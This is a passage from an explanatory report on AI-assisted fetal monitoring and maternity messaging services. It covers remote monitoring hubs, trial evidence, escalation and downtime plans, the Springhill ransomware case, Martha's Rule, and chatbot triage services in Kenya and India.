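At the end of the trial, 79% of the 66 nurses who replied to a survey thought the hub had made the unit safer, compared with 31% of the 49 doctors and midwives. However, the nurses' average rating of the unit's safety barely changed over the trial, from 82.5 to 82.9 out of 100. The doctors' and midwives' average rating fell from 88.8 to 82.6, which could be due to chance. The nurses may have valued having an experienced colleague to consult, which helps a new nurse on a night shift but doesn't necessarily mean that fewer babies are injured.

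### How many births a fair test needs

OB HUB could hardly have shown a benefit even if it had one, because cooling is so rare. Suppose a hub halves the rate from 0.25% to 0.125%. The formula used earlier for the fetal ECG trial gives the number of births needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0025 + 0.00125) / (0.0025 − 0.00125)²

n ≈ 7.85 × 2,400 ≈ 18,800

The hospitals would therefore need about 19,000 births before the hub opened and another 19,000 afterwards. At the trial's rate, that would take seven and a half years. The trial had about 2,500 births in each group, so its chance of detecting a halving was less than one in five.

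After the trial, the hospitals' owner approved an expansion to six more hospitals, which would put about 12,000 labours a year under the hub's monitoring. At that rate, reaching 19,000 births would take about 19 months, but staffing, guidelines and the mix of patients can all change meanwhile. A stronger design would connect hospitals to the hub in random order, so that connected hospitals could be compared with unconnected ones over the same period. This design would need more than 19,000 births per group, because births in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

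### Larger and longer studies in Louisiana and Japan

Ochsner Health, based in New Orleans, connected five hospitals to a central monitoring service in stages. Martin, Price-Haywood and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Term Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Admissions*, compared 19,392 births before and after the change. They counted full-term babies who unexpectedly needed intensive care, which is much more common than cooling.

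Before adjustment, the odds of admission were 14% lower with the service. After adjustment for differences between the women, they were 8% lower, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 6% higher, so the service may have had no effect on admissions. The adjusted odds of a caesarean were also 8% lower, which was statistically significant. If the caesarean rate was 30% before the service, it would fall to about 28%.

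The caesarean result is mildly reassuring, because having a second person watching for problems could easily have led to more operations. But Martin and colleagues did not randomise women or hospitals, and caesarean rates can change for many reasons.

A Japanese network gave the outside observer more authority. In June 2012, seven small hospitals in Miyazaki prefecture gained a link to two larger centres, where at least one specialist was supposed to be watching the traces at all hours. *The Regional Centralization of Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Michikata, Sameshima and colleagues, 2016) describes no software for ranking the traces. The specialists looked for abnormal patterns on screens in places such as the nursing centre and operating rooms. When they found one, they phoned the obstetrician at the small hospital with advice.

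Across all 9,139 births in the district, the network made no measurable difference. The share of babies with a cord pH below 7.1 was 0.33% before and 0.29% after, and caesareans and deaths did not change significantly. The researchers then divided the small hospitals by how they had used the link.

| Cord pH below 7.1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals linked for more than 95% of births | 10 of 2,327 (0.43%) | 3 of 2,748 (0.11%) |
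| Three hospitals linked for less than 5% of births | 2 of 1,142 (0.18%) | 4 of 1,298 (0.31%) |

The fall in the first group is only weak evidence that the network worked, although it was statistically significant and is what an effective network would produce. The hospitals chose how much to use the link, so those that used it continuously may have differed in other ways. The numbers are tiny, and the changes in the two groups do not differ significantly. Some of the babies had suffered sudden events such as a detached placenta, which advice on the trace was unlikely to prevent. Without those cases and others with no usable trace, the fall was from six babies to one and not quite significant.

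The record of phone calls shows more about how such a service works. Over eight months, the specialists intervened in 28 of 773 labours, most often because the local obstetrician had missed a late deceleration or mistaken it for a less serious kind. They recommended an emergency caesarean in 11 cases, a quick vaginal birth in ten and continued observation in six. In the remaining case, they sent a doctor. Only one of the 28 babies had a pH below 7.1.

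In Miyazaki, perinatal specialists advised doctors who mostly handled low-risk births, so the advice had authority. An American hub nurse who phones a labour ward has less authority, and the people she calls may have as much experience as she does. A hospital should not expect the Miyazaki result from that kind of hub.

### NEST and the newer American hubs

The University of Maryland Medical System opened a hub called NEST in the summer of 2024. *UMMS Rolls Out Virtual 'NEST' to Support Bedside Care Teams* (Janard, 2025) reports that the hub covers every labour in the system's hospitals, about 9,000 a year. PeriGen's software sorts the traces by urgency and flags possible problems, and nurses verify each flag before acting on it.

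TechTarget's *Using remote fetal monitoring to enhance labor and delivery* reports that NEST has 16 nurses, who each needed at least five years' labour ward experience and a national certificate in fetal monitoring to be hired. Sometimes a nurse does not call about an abnormal pattern because the notes explain it. When she does call, she asks about the doctor's plan and keeps track of time, but does not recommend treatment. The nurses have also visited the hospitals and invited ward staff to the hub, which should make it easier for staff to take a call from someone outside the room.

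Cristina Haas, the hub's nurse manager, told TechTarget that NEST had sped up some births and helped new nurses take concerns to senior staff. She also said the system supports equal care because the hub works from heart-rate data without information on race. That may remove one source of bias, but it does not correct for the poorer signal from women with a high body mass.

NEST had no outcome data when TechTarget's article appeared, and none seems to have followed by early December 2026. Other hospital groups are investing anyway. *How to Implement Virtual Monitoring in Labor and Delivery* (Cheney, 2025) reports that OSF HealthCare, another American system, began continuous remote monitoring in October 2025, using software that also draws on the mother's history and vital signs. In March 2026 NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) announced that it would spend $2.75 million on PeriGen's software,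 which shows patients on a colour-coded board, and that it planned to install it in all 11 of its hospitals that year. Neither announcement included evidence of better outcomes.

### Nurses taken from the bedside

The most practical objection to hubs is that they use experienced nurses whom the wards also need. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five nurses working 36 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If Denver's women were each monitored for 12 hours, an average of about eight would have been in labour at any one time. The two nurses in a fully staffed hub could instead have given one-to-one care to a quarter of them.

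Nurses surveyed about a similar role elsewhere saw benefits in it, but thought moving a nurse from the bedside was unsustainable when the ward was full. Denver's managers evidently agreed when they closed the hub for a tenth of its shifts. This was probably the right decision for the women on the ward, but the hub is flawed as a safety net because the staff shortages that close it also make mistakes at the bedside more likely.

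A hub that covers more hospitals spreads the cost, but each hub nurse then has more traces to watch and is less likely to know the people she phones. A separate team such as NEST's avoids competing with the bedside for the same nurses hour by hour, but the hospitals still have to recruit its nurses from somewhere. A unit that cannot provide one-to-one care in labour should usually spend the money on that first. The case for a hub is stronger where bedside posts are filled but many staff are new.

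### What a ranked list can hide

Ranking lets one nurse cover many labours because she can ignore most of them most of the time. If the software ranks a sick baby low, her experience is no help. The share of deteriorating babies who get timely help from a hub is roughly:

share flagged × share of flags the nurse recognises as serious × share of calls that bring timely action

With invented values of 70%, 80% and 90%, the result is about 50%. A nurse who never misjudged a flag would raise it only to 63%. The result could never exceed the 70% that the software flags.

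People who watch every trace without ranking may miss critical signals. Michikata and colleagues cite earlier work in which people detected such signals less accurately as the number of displays grew. In their network, 745 of 773 labours needed no comment. The researchers assumed that the specialists were watching continuously but did not measure this.

A reasonable compromise is to let the ranking set the order of work and add a regular check of every trace. Checking twelve traces hourly, at two minutes each, would take 24 minutes of every hour. During the check, the nurse should hide the colours until she has made her own judgement. Denver had a partial version of this check, in which hub nurses joined by phone when the larger hospital discussed all current traces every four hours.

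The hub also depends on what ward staff record. At OSF HealthCare, a hub nurse who gets an alert checks whether the bedside nurse has recorded the expected treatment, and does not call if it is there. This avoids interrupting staff who are already dealing with the problem, but a nurse in the middle of an emergency may not have recorded anything. A recorded treatment may also not have worked, so it is essential that hub nurses call if the pattern continues after treatment, as OSF's do.

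### Why an alert needs an agreed response

In INFANT's worst cases, most preventable harm came after staff had recognised the abnormal trace, so a hub's call has to lead to a decision. Staff can decide faster if they agree beforehand which findings require which actions.

English policy now emphasises this too. THIS Institute's *Avoiding Brain Injury in Childbirth (ABC) collaboration* describes poor monitoring of heart-rate changes, and poor response to them, as one of the most common contributors to preventable harm. The UK government's *New NHS programme to reduce brain injury in childbirth* announced a national rollout of the ABC programme, which trains staff to recognise a baby in distress and act quickly. In North West London, the part of the programme on detecting and responding to a deteriorating baby is due in 2026–27, according to Imperial College Health Partners' *Reducing avoidable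 brain injury in birth, a system-wide approach*.

Some American hospitals require a clinician to go to the bedside as soon as the software raises an alarm. Steven Clark, an obstetrician at Baylor College of Medicine, described a case in Siwicki's *AI-powered perinatal monitoring system cuts newborn intensive care admission at Baylor*. Subtle late decelerations appeared while the woman's own nurse was handling other emergencies. A different nurse responded to the alarm, confirmed the problem and called the doctor, and the baby was born healthy. One case proves little, but it is a good argument for making someone responsible for responding even when the assigned nurse is busy.

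### Tying defined abnormalities to actions

Clark had earlier led the main study of this idea, *Recognition and response to electronic fetal heart rate patterns* (Clark, Meyers and colleagues, 2015), which followed 14,398 women given oxytocin to induce labour. Too much oxytocin can make contractions so frequent that the baby cannot recover between them, but staff can lower the dose within seconds. The study examined what happened when staff lowered it in response to defined warning signs.

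Miller (2015), in *How can electronic fetal heart-rate monitoring best improve neonatal outcomes*, a commentary on the study, lists the limits. Over the previous 30 minutes, the trace had to meet all of these:

- at least one acceleration, or adequate variability for ten minutes
- no more than one late deceleration
- no more than two variable decelerations (dips with no fixed timing) that lasted over 60 seconds and fell more than 60 beats below the baseline

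Contractions had similar limits, such as no more than five in ten minutes over any 20-minute period. If the trace or the contractions broke a limit, staff were supposed to reduce the oxytocin. They also had to complete a safety checklist every 30 minutes. People are less likely to disagree about whether a trace contains two late decelerations than about whether it "looks worrying".

The first three rows below compare women by whether staff reduced oxytocin when the heart rate broke a limit, and the last two compare them by whether staff followed the checklist. The Apgar score is a quick rating, out of ten, of a newborn's condition.

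| | Staff did this | Staff did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced oxytocin: baby needed intensive care | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Reduced oxytocin: Apgar score below 7 at five minutes | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Reduced oxytocin: caesarean | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| Followed the checklist: baby needed intensive care | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Followed the checklist: caesarean | 15.8% | 18.8% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that monitoring improves babies' outcomes when staff combine clear definitions with specific actions. Miller overstates the evidence in thinking that the data clearly support this, because the study did not randomise anyone. Staff who followed the rules may also have been more careful in other ways or may have had fewer patients, and completing a checklist every half hour is easier in an uneventful labour.

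The caesarean figures also point in opposite directions. If reducing the oxytocin caused both differences in the first group, for every 1,000 women whose babies had an abnormal heart rate, 14 fewer babies would need intensive care and 91 more women would have a caesarean. Staff may instead have reduced the drug mainly when the trace looked worst, and many of those women would have needed a caesarean anyway. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a unit that adopts such a rule should track caesareans from the first day.

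Siwicki's headline credits AI with the fall in intensive care admissions, but the supporting figures come from Clark and colleagues' study of checklists and oxytocin. PeriGen's software applies similar definitions, but this does not show that installing it would produce the same result.

### Writing the escalation steps

A written response plan has to cover both what treatment to give and which staff to call. NICE guidance covers much of the treatment, including changing the mother's position, reducing oxytocin and, if contractions are too frequent, offering a drug to relax the womb. NICE also tells staff to get an urgent review by an obstetrician or senior midwife if a suspicious trace occurs alongside a risk factor such as infection or slow progress. If the baby's heart rate falls for three minutes, staff should urgently call an obstetrician and prepare for the birth, including by requesting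 newborn specialists.

Apart from the nine-minute rule, NICE mostly says "urgent" without giving a time limit. Each unit has to decide what "urgent" means on a night when the obstetrician is in theatre. The sequence below is one possible starting point for a hub. No trial supports these exact times, and a unit should test them in drills.

| Situation | Next step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a trace | The hub nurse checks the trace and the record | 5 minutes |
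| She is concerned | She phones the bedside midwife, and they agree a plan and a time to recheck | Immediately |
| The midwife does not answer | The charge nurse sends someone to the room | 2 minutes |
| The trace has not improved by the recheck | The hub nurse phones the obstetrician directly | 10 minutes after the plan began |
| The obstetrician cannot come | The named deputy takes over | 5 minutes |
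| The heart rate has fallen for 3 minutes | Whoever notices calls the emergency team and skips the other steps | Immediately |

Junior staff may hesitate to challenge a senior doctor, so the wording of the call matters too. The Denver hospitals taught two scripts. SBAR covers the situation, background, caller's assessment and recommendation. CUS gives a nurse three increasingly firm phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The person taking the call should repeat the agreed action and the time of the recheck, so that both know who is doing what.

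NICE asks staff who decide to speed up a birth to record when they sought the urgent review and when they made the decision. A hub can add the times of the alert, the phone call and the clinician's arrival at the bedside. If it usually takes four minutes to phone and 25 for a doctor to arrive, a faster alert will save very little time, and the unit should work on getting the doctor there sooner.

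## Handling disagreement and system failure

A doctor at the bedside may disagree with the software about the baby's condition. The software, the monitors or the whole computer network may also fail. A maternity unit has to decide in advance what staff will do in each case.

### Two kinds of disagreement

If the software raises an alarm and the clinician sees nothing wrong, someone should check the baby again within minutes, before anyone decides on surgery. Staff can also start treatment that is easy to reverse and does little harm if the alarm is false, such as moving the mother, giving her fluids or reducing oxytocin. ACOG recommends trying such measures before a caesarean for Category II traces, the broad middle group in the American system.

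A clinician who is worried when the software's output is reassuring should escalate her concern as she would without the software. NICE advises a lower threshold for escalation when any risk factor is present. Its list of risk factors includes signs that do not appear on the trace, such as pain that feels different from normal contraction pain.

Both rules lead to a check because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes and does far less harm than a missed case or a needless caesarean. Neither rule should delay an emergency response. If staff suspect a prolapsed cord or a ruptured womb, they should prepare for the birth while they check.

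Santangelo and colleagues describe a similar procedure for any conflict with an AI recommendation. The clinician rechecks the inputs, re-examines the patient, asks for a second human opinion if there is time, follows the course they can justify clinically, and records why they disagreed. If the woman has the capacity to decide, her informed choice among the clinically reasonable options prevails. She can only make an informed choice if staff tell her about the disagreement.

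### Checks that do not depend on the disputed output

| Check | What it can settle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling the mother's pulse while listening to the baby | Whether the monitor has picked up the mother's heart | The two rates may be similar |
| Bedside ultrasound | Whether the baby's heart is beating | Someone has to fetch the scanner |
| Scalp electrode | Whether a poor external signal is to blame | It can record the mother's pulse if the baby has died |
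| Scalp stimulation | Whether the baby's heart rate rises in response to touch | A baby who does not respond may still be well |
| Blood sample from the scalp | How acidic the baby's blood is | It is invasive and takes time |
| Senior review | Whether the reading and the plan make sense | The reviewer may repeat the error if she sees only the trace |

Staff should first confirm whether they are recording the baby's heartbeat or the mother's. NICE tells them to distinguish the two at least hourly, and at least every five minutes in the second stage of labour. If they are still unsure in the second stage and cannot get a reading from a scalp electrode, NICE advises speeding up the birth. It also advises using the electrode only while monitoring the mother's pulse.

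In scalp stimulation, a clinician rubs the baby's head during a vaginal examination and watches for an acceleration. NICE suggests considering either scalp stimulation or speeding up the birth when a suspicious trace occurs alongside a problem such as infection or slow progress.

A unit should not require blood sampling to settle a disagreement before acting on a concern. Sampling measures acidity directly, but NICE found only very limited evidence, which suggested that it does not improve outcomes compared with CTG alone or with CTG plus scalp stimulation. This evidence is too limited to show that sampling is useless. ACOG recommends against routine use of two other technologies, ST-segment analysis, which is based on the shape of the baby's ECG, and sensors that measure the baby's oxygen level during labour.

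A senior review helps partly because the reviewer has not yet settled on an explanation. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026) describe how clinicians under stress can fixate on one feature and miss others. They found only limited evidence for most remedies, and few studies in obstetrics specifically. As with "fresh eyes" reviews, the reviewer should form her own view, here by examining the woman, before hearing anyone else's.

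### Do these rules waste a good model?

One objection is that models are often right when clinicians overrule them, as DeepCTG 1.0 was in 67.5% of disagreements in its reader study. Another is that interventions increase when either the clinician or the model can raise a concern but neither can cancel one.

The 1,000 hypothetical labours used earlier can test both objections. The table again assumes that the obstetricians and DeepCTG 1.0 make independent errors.

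| Who flags the baby | Affected babies | Healthy babies | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 27 | 43% |
| Software only | 25 | 81 | 23% |
| Obstetricians only | 25 | 198 | 11% |
| Neither | 30 | 594 | 5% |

The software is right in 223 of the 329 disagreements (68%), but in 198 of those the correct call was not flagging a healthy baby. When only the software raises an alarm, it is wrong 77% of the time, so going straight to surgery each time would mean 81 unnecessary operations.

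The first objection is still partly correct. A baby flagged only by the software is twice as likely to be affected as one flagged only by the obstetricians, so staff should not dismiss an alarm from the software alone after a glance at the trace. When the obstetricians have flagged a baby, a reassuring output from the software lowers the estimated risk from 17% to 11%. That could reasonably help a doctor decide whether to wait once the checks are complete, but it cannot justify skipping them, because 11% is more than twice the risk for babies whom nobody flagged.

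The second objection applies mainly to the software's alarms. Staff would have acted on the obstetricians' concerns without the software, so protecting those concerns adds no interventions. It only gives up a possible saving. Responding to lone alarms does add some. Suppose the fresh check correctly identifies 80% of affected babies and clears 70% of healthy ones, which are invented figures:

affected babies still causing concern = 25 × 0.8 = 20

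healthy babies still causing concern = 81 × 0.3 ≈ 24

If all 44 led to a caesarean, the unit would perform 24 unnecessary operations per 1,000 labours to help up to 20 affected babies. Some units might accept this trade-off, but the unnecessary surgery is a substantial burden, and the result depends heavily on the quality of the check.

A unit might eventually let reassuring software outputs override some concerns if its own records showed that this was safe, but it would need many records. Even if 300 babies in a row were healthy after the software had disagreed with a worried clinician, the true share of affected babies in such cases could still be as high as 1%.

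### The Springhill ransomware attack

In July 2019, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, hit Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama. Miliard reports in *Hospital ransomware attack led to infant's death, lawsuit alleges* that the hospital's systems were offline for more than three weeks and staff went back to paper charts. According to FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, the hospital kept seeing its normal number of patients. The attack had disabled fetal heartbeat monitoring equipment in 12 delivery rooms.

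Teiranni Kidd gave birth there on 17 July. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, had severe brain injuries and died at nine months old, according to the Associated Press article *Suit Blames Baby's Death on Cyberattack at Alabama Hospital* (2021).

Kidd's lawsuit, as described by HIPAA Journal, alleged that the nurses' station had no fetal monitoring information and that the only record was on paper at the bedside. Electronic patient records and a wireless system for locating staff were also down. She alleged that distracted staff failed to carry out tests that would have shown the umbilical cord around the baby's neck, and that nobody had told her about the attack.

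*A Death Due to Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of text messages that the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell, sent to the nurse manager. She wrote that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the monitor readout, and that the outcome was "preventable". The messages are good evidence that the readout did not reach her, but weaker evidence that a caesarean would have saved the baby, because she wrote them knowing how the birth had ended.

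According to an Associated Press report, the hospital said any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack, while the doctor denied doing anything that harmed the baby. This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* reports that the two sides agreed to settle in April 2024. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Kidd filed a motion the next month saying the hospital had not paid. There appears to have been no verdict on whether the attack caused the baby's death.

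The reports do not mention AI. But if the lawsuit's account is right, the trace was still available at the bedside, while the people who would normally have watched it from elsewhere could no longer see it. An attack on a remote hub's network could have the same effect. A downtime plan therefore has to replace those people as well as the data.

### Noticing that a system has failed

Staff may not notice that a model has stopped scoring traces, so each display should show when it last received a heart rate and when the model last produced a score. A separate device should raise an alarm if the scores stop, because a crashed server cannot report its own failure.

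Staff can also test the whole system at the start of each shift by playing a stored abnormal recording through a test bed and confirming that the alert reaches the right phone. This would reveal a broken paging link even when the model is working.

A system may also keep running after it has become unreliable. Santangelo and colleagues warn that manipulated data or a compromised update can alter a model's recommendations. During a suspected cyberattack, staff should therefore disregard the model's outputs even if the screens look normal.

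### Working during an outage

The response depends on what has failed.

| What has failed | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The model only | Hide old scores and read the traces by the usual rules |
| The central display or hub | Assign someone with no other duties to go round and read every trace |
| Wireless sensors | Move the base unit and the woman closer together, then switch to wired sensors if the signal does not return |
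| The bedside monitors | Give spare monitors to the women at highest risk and listen to the other babies at intervals |
| Records, phones or staff locators | Use paper forms, printed rotas, radios and a person to carry messages |

A midwife listens to the baby's heartbeat at intervals with a handheld ultrasound device or a Pinard stethoscope, a small trumpet that she places on the mother's abdomen. NICE tells her to listen for at least one minute immediately after a contraction, at least every 15 minutes in established labour and at least every five minutes in the second stage. She feels the mother's pulse hourly at first, then every time she listens in the second stage. If she can't find a heartbeat, she offers an urgent ultrasound scan.

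ACOG reports longer intervals from two American professional bodies, of 15 to 30 minutes in active labour and 5 to 15 in the second stage. It says there is minimal evidence on the best frequency. Whatever the interval, the midwife can miss a short event. If a three-minute fall in heart rate happened at a random time, the chance that some of it would coincide with one minute of listening is:

every 15 minutes: (3 + 1) / 15 ≈ 27%

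every 5 minutes: (3 + 1) / 5 = 80%

Listening just after contractions improves the odds of hearing falls that contractions cause.

Both guidelines intend this method for women at low risk, and ACOG also excludes women receiving oxytocin. Many women on continuous CTG are on it because they have a risk factor, so listening is a poorer substitute for them. A unit should keep some monitors that run on batteries, print on paper and need no network. If it does not have enough, a senior doctor should review each woman on oxytocin and decide whether to reduce or stop the drug. NICE usually recommends starting continuous CTG if the baby's heart rate is worrying. The unit has to plan whether staff will transfer the woman or speed up the birth if that is impossible.

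The unit should also reduce the number of women who need monitoring. It can ask other hospitals to take new arrivals, and it can postpone planned inductions when that is safe. Kidd, for example, had come to Springhill for a scheduled labour.

Listening takes a lot of staff time. If each check takes three minutes, including the pulse and the notes, a woman in the first stage needs 12 minutes an hour and a woman in the second stage needs 36. With nine women in the first stage and three in the second:

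9 × 12 + 3 × 36 = 216 minutes of work an hour

That would fully occupy nearly four people. A midwife looking after two women in the second stage would need 72 minutes in every hour. The plan therefore needs a list of extra staff to call and a person responsible for calling them.

In March 2026, NICE removed its instructions on where to record these readings, because units use different record systems. Each unit should therefore choose a paper form before an outage happens. It can also print a one-page summary for each woman every shift, with her risk factors, drugs, allergies and blood group. During an outage, staff should tell women about it and how it changes their monitoring.

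When the system returns, staff can go through these steps before relying on it again:

1. Check that each trace belongs to the right woman and that the clocks agree.
2. Confirm that the model's version and settings are the ones the unit approved.
3. Replay stored normal and abnormal recordings and compare the scores with earlier results.
4. Wait until the model has enough new trace, which for DeepCTG 1.0 is 30 minutes.
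5. Enter the important findings from the paper notes, and continue manual checks for an agreed period.

### Switching a model off

Any clinician should be free to disregard an output for their own patient. The midwife in charge of the shift should also be able to hide the model's outputs across the whole unit without asking a manager or the supplier. The outputs can stay hidden until the named person responsible for the system and a senior clinician agree to restore them.

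Reasonable grounds for switching it off include:

- a score attached to the wrong woman
- the same unexplained error twice in one shift
- an update or a new type of monitor that nobody has tested with the model
- a suspected cyberattack

Santangelo and colleagues also call for hospitals to set limits on how much worse a system may perform for some groups of women, and to suspend or restrict it if the harm exceeds those limits. They want a rollback plan in place before a high-risk tool goes live.

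Switching off a useful model does some harm, because staff lose its correct alerts. The harm is much greater if the unit has cut its own checks since installing the model. Staffing should therefore never fall below what the downtime plan requires.

### Keeping the skills that staff will need

Staff can't fall back on skills they no longer practise. A response to the BMJ's summary of the NICE guidance objects that few midwives train with the Pinard stethoscope and that scanners take valuable time to fetch and connect. It argues that a scalp electrode is better for telling the mother's heart rate from the baby's. That may be right in normal conditions, but an electrode needs a working monitor, so the lack of Pinard training is also a reason to teach it.

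Units can preserve the skill of listening to the fetal heart through ordinary care, since NICE recommends this method for low-risk women. Reading traces without a model, however, needs deliberate practice. Midwives could grade some traces each month with the software's output hidden and compare their readings with those of experienced colleagues.

Drills can test the rest of the plan. Boitor and colleagues consider simulation particularly effective for showing staff how stress narrows attention, provided that staff discuss the exercise afterwards. A useful outage drill would measure how long staff take to check every baby. It should include a night shift, when fewer people are available.

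### Reviews requested by women and families

A woman may notice that something is wrong before the software or the staff do. In England, Martha's Rule lets patients and families ask for an urgent review by a different team if they think staff are not responding to a patient's deterioration. Staff can ask for a review too, and they must ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 after staff failed to respond to her family's concerns.

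The UK government announced on 24 June 2026 that Martha's Rule would cover every maternity and neonatal ward in England. According to its *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 15 maternity and neonatal settings had already piloted the rule. The announcement followed a review of maternity care in Nottingham, which found that staff had ignored women and dismissed complaints.

The extension is not yet complete. In *Publication of Baroness Amos’ independent investigation into maternity and neonatal services*, NHS England tells trusts to begin in 2026/27 and to include triage units and antenatal, labour and postnatal wards. Its *Martha’s Rule* standards cite a contract deadline of 31 March 2027 for the rule's three components but give no separate date for maternity. In December 2026, a woman should therefore ask whether her unit has the service and how to call it.

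Results from general hospital wards are encouraging. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls since September 2024, of which 4,336 (32%) concerned acute deterioration. More than half of the deterioration calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Deterioration was the concern in 60% of calls from staff, 29% of those from families and 20% of those from patients. Many of the remaining calls were about other problems with care, such as poor communication or delayed tests.

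Automatic scores can also miss deterioration. Among deterioration calls with an earlier warning score on record, 81% of the scores would not have triggered escalation. In 69% of those cases, the patient then needed a transfer or a change in treatment. The 81% figure can't be applied to all deteriorating patients, because families usually have less reason to call when a score has already triggered a response.

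People do not have equal access to the service. NHS England (2026) reports that people with higher education were four times as likely to know about it. A maternity unit should explain it to every woman on arrival, in a language she understands.

The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) notes that the rule is not a general second-opinion service and does not entitle a patient to a particular treatment. In labour, the reviewer has to arrive within minutes and be able to assess the baby, which a general critical care nurse may not be trained to do. Each unit should name an obstetrician or senior midwife from outside the woman's own team as the reviewer for every shift. That person should examine the woman whatever the software shows, and staff should never refuse her a review because the model's score is green.

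## Overseeing chatbots and language models used in pregnancy

A woman on a maternity ward can ask another team to examine her, but one who texts a question from home gets only a text reply, which a language model may have written. Some services receive thousands of these messages a day, too many for clinicians to read every exchange.

The most dangerous error is false reassurance. A poor answer about diet seldom does lasting harm, but a reassuring reply about bleeding, severe headache or reduced fetal movement can keep a woman at home while she or her baby gets worse. Nobody can see that she looks ill, and the software has little information beyond what she writes. *Technology in support of maternity* (Alramamneh) describes a Kenyan woman who was seven months pregnant and had been losing a lot of blood for three days. When a helpdesk worker phoned, she said she had thought it was normal.

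Many women will also ask general chatbots about their pregnancy, and no maternity service oversees these chatbots. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, reports that 16% of American adults consult a chatbot about their health at least monthly. A maternity unit can't review those answers, but it can give every woman safety-net advice early in pregnancy about which symptoms need urgent care, whatever a chatbot tells her, and whom to call.

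### A hybrid design in five steps

A messaging service can divide the work between software and people like this:

1. Software checks every message for danger signs, using what the service knows about the woman, such as her stage of pregnancy.
2. If it finds one, it immediately texts her to seek care and moves her to the top of a human helpdesk's list.
3. For routine questions, the model either drafts an answer for a nurse to approve or sends one itself.
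4. Clinicians review a sample of the answers that went out without approval.
5. Someone contacts each woman who reported a danger sign to confirm that she reached care.

PROMPTS, a free text-message service run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, shows how much work oversight involves. Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, reports that three million Kenyan women have enrolled and send 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. Software answers about 70% of these within minutes and passes the rest to about a dozen helpdesk staff. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, a more recent profile, puts the volume above 15,000 a day across four African countries.

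Alramamneh reports that about 7% of messages contain danger signs and trigger a phone call. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpdesk that works around the clock and responds to high-priority messages within a minute. A service should also measure how long the slowest 1% of urgent messages wait for a response, because a short typical wait can hide dangerous delays.

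The choice in step 3 depends on volume. At 12,000 questions a day, PROMPTS would send about 8,400 answers automatically. If a nurse took 30 seconds to approve each one, the work would take 70 hours a day, which would require about a dozen nurses working 40 hours a week. A hospital that gets 100 messages a day should approve every draft, which would take less than an hour.

Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the model classifies the type and urgency of questions with 90% to 93% accuracy. That figure is not enough to judge safety, because if 7% of messages contained danger signs, software that labelled every message as routine would be right about urgency 93% of the time. A service also needs to know the model's sensitivity, meaning the share of messages with danger signs that it flags as urgent. Measuring this requires clinicians to label a set of messages independently.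 Alramamneh reports another estimate from Jacaranda, that the program makes errors in 30% of cases. Those errors may include unhelpful answers as well as wrong sorting.

In 2025 Jacaranda was still working on linking a woman's second question to her first. Without that link, a severe headache in one text and blurred vision in the next could look like two lesser problems, although together they can be signs of pre-eclampsia. AWS (2025), which supplies Jacaranda's computing, describes a woman who mentioned both symptoms in one question. The software flagged the question, the helpdesk urged her to seek care at once, and she had a healthy baby a few weeks later.

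Jacaranda Health reports that 85% of women flagged with a danger sign go to hospital. If 840 women a day are flagged (7% of 12,000), about 126 do not go. The follow-up call matters most for these women, and the caller should ask what is stopping them. Money may be one obstacle. In the study by Vatsa and colleagues, only 27% of women could easily find 2,000 shillings (less than $20) if someone in the household needed treatment.

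### The randomised trial of PROMPTS

Vatsa and colleagues randomly assigned 40 Kenyan health facilities either to invite pregnant women to join PROMPTS or to continue as usual. They recruited 6,139 women in late 2021 and later interviewed them by phone. At the facilities that offered PROMPTS, 85% of women said they had received advice messages, compared with 9% at the others.

| What women reported | Without the offer | With the offer |
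|---|---|---|
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
| Sought care for their own danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in the newborn | 22% | 23% |

The rise in postnatal visits is the best supported of these results. The difference on a combined measure of the last three rows was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that PROMPTS gets more women with danger signs to care. The trial was also too small to detect an effect on health outcomes, and it relied on what women remembered and chose to report.

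The trial tested an older version of the service. Jacaranda introduced its own Swahili language model in 2024, and no randomised trial of the newer version appears to have reported results by early December 2026.

### Letting written rules decide what is urgent

Noora Health, a non-profit working in India, has published much more detail about triage errors. Its nurses answer over 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, most of them about mothers and newborns. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explain why the organisation replaced its first triage system. That system used a language model to compare each message with a list of danger signs and classify it as an emergency or not. Staff had to read the model's written reasoning one message at a time to find out why it had made a mistake.

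In the new system, the model translates the message into English and picks out symptoms from a fixed list of 184, along with details such as the trimester. A separate program then applies rules written by clinicians. Reduced fetal movement, for example, counts as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. Burning urination counts only if the woman also has a fever.

The researchers compared the systems on 427 real messages, of which clinicians had labelled 147 as emergencies. The counts below follow from their percentages.

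| | Model with a list of danger signs | Model given the clinicians' rules | Separate program applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 83 | 123 | 119 |
| Emergencies missed | 64 | 24 | 28 |
| False alarms | 44 | 87 | 73 |
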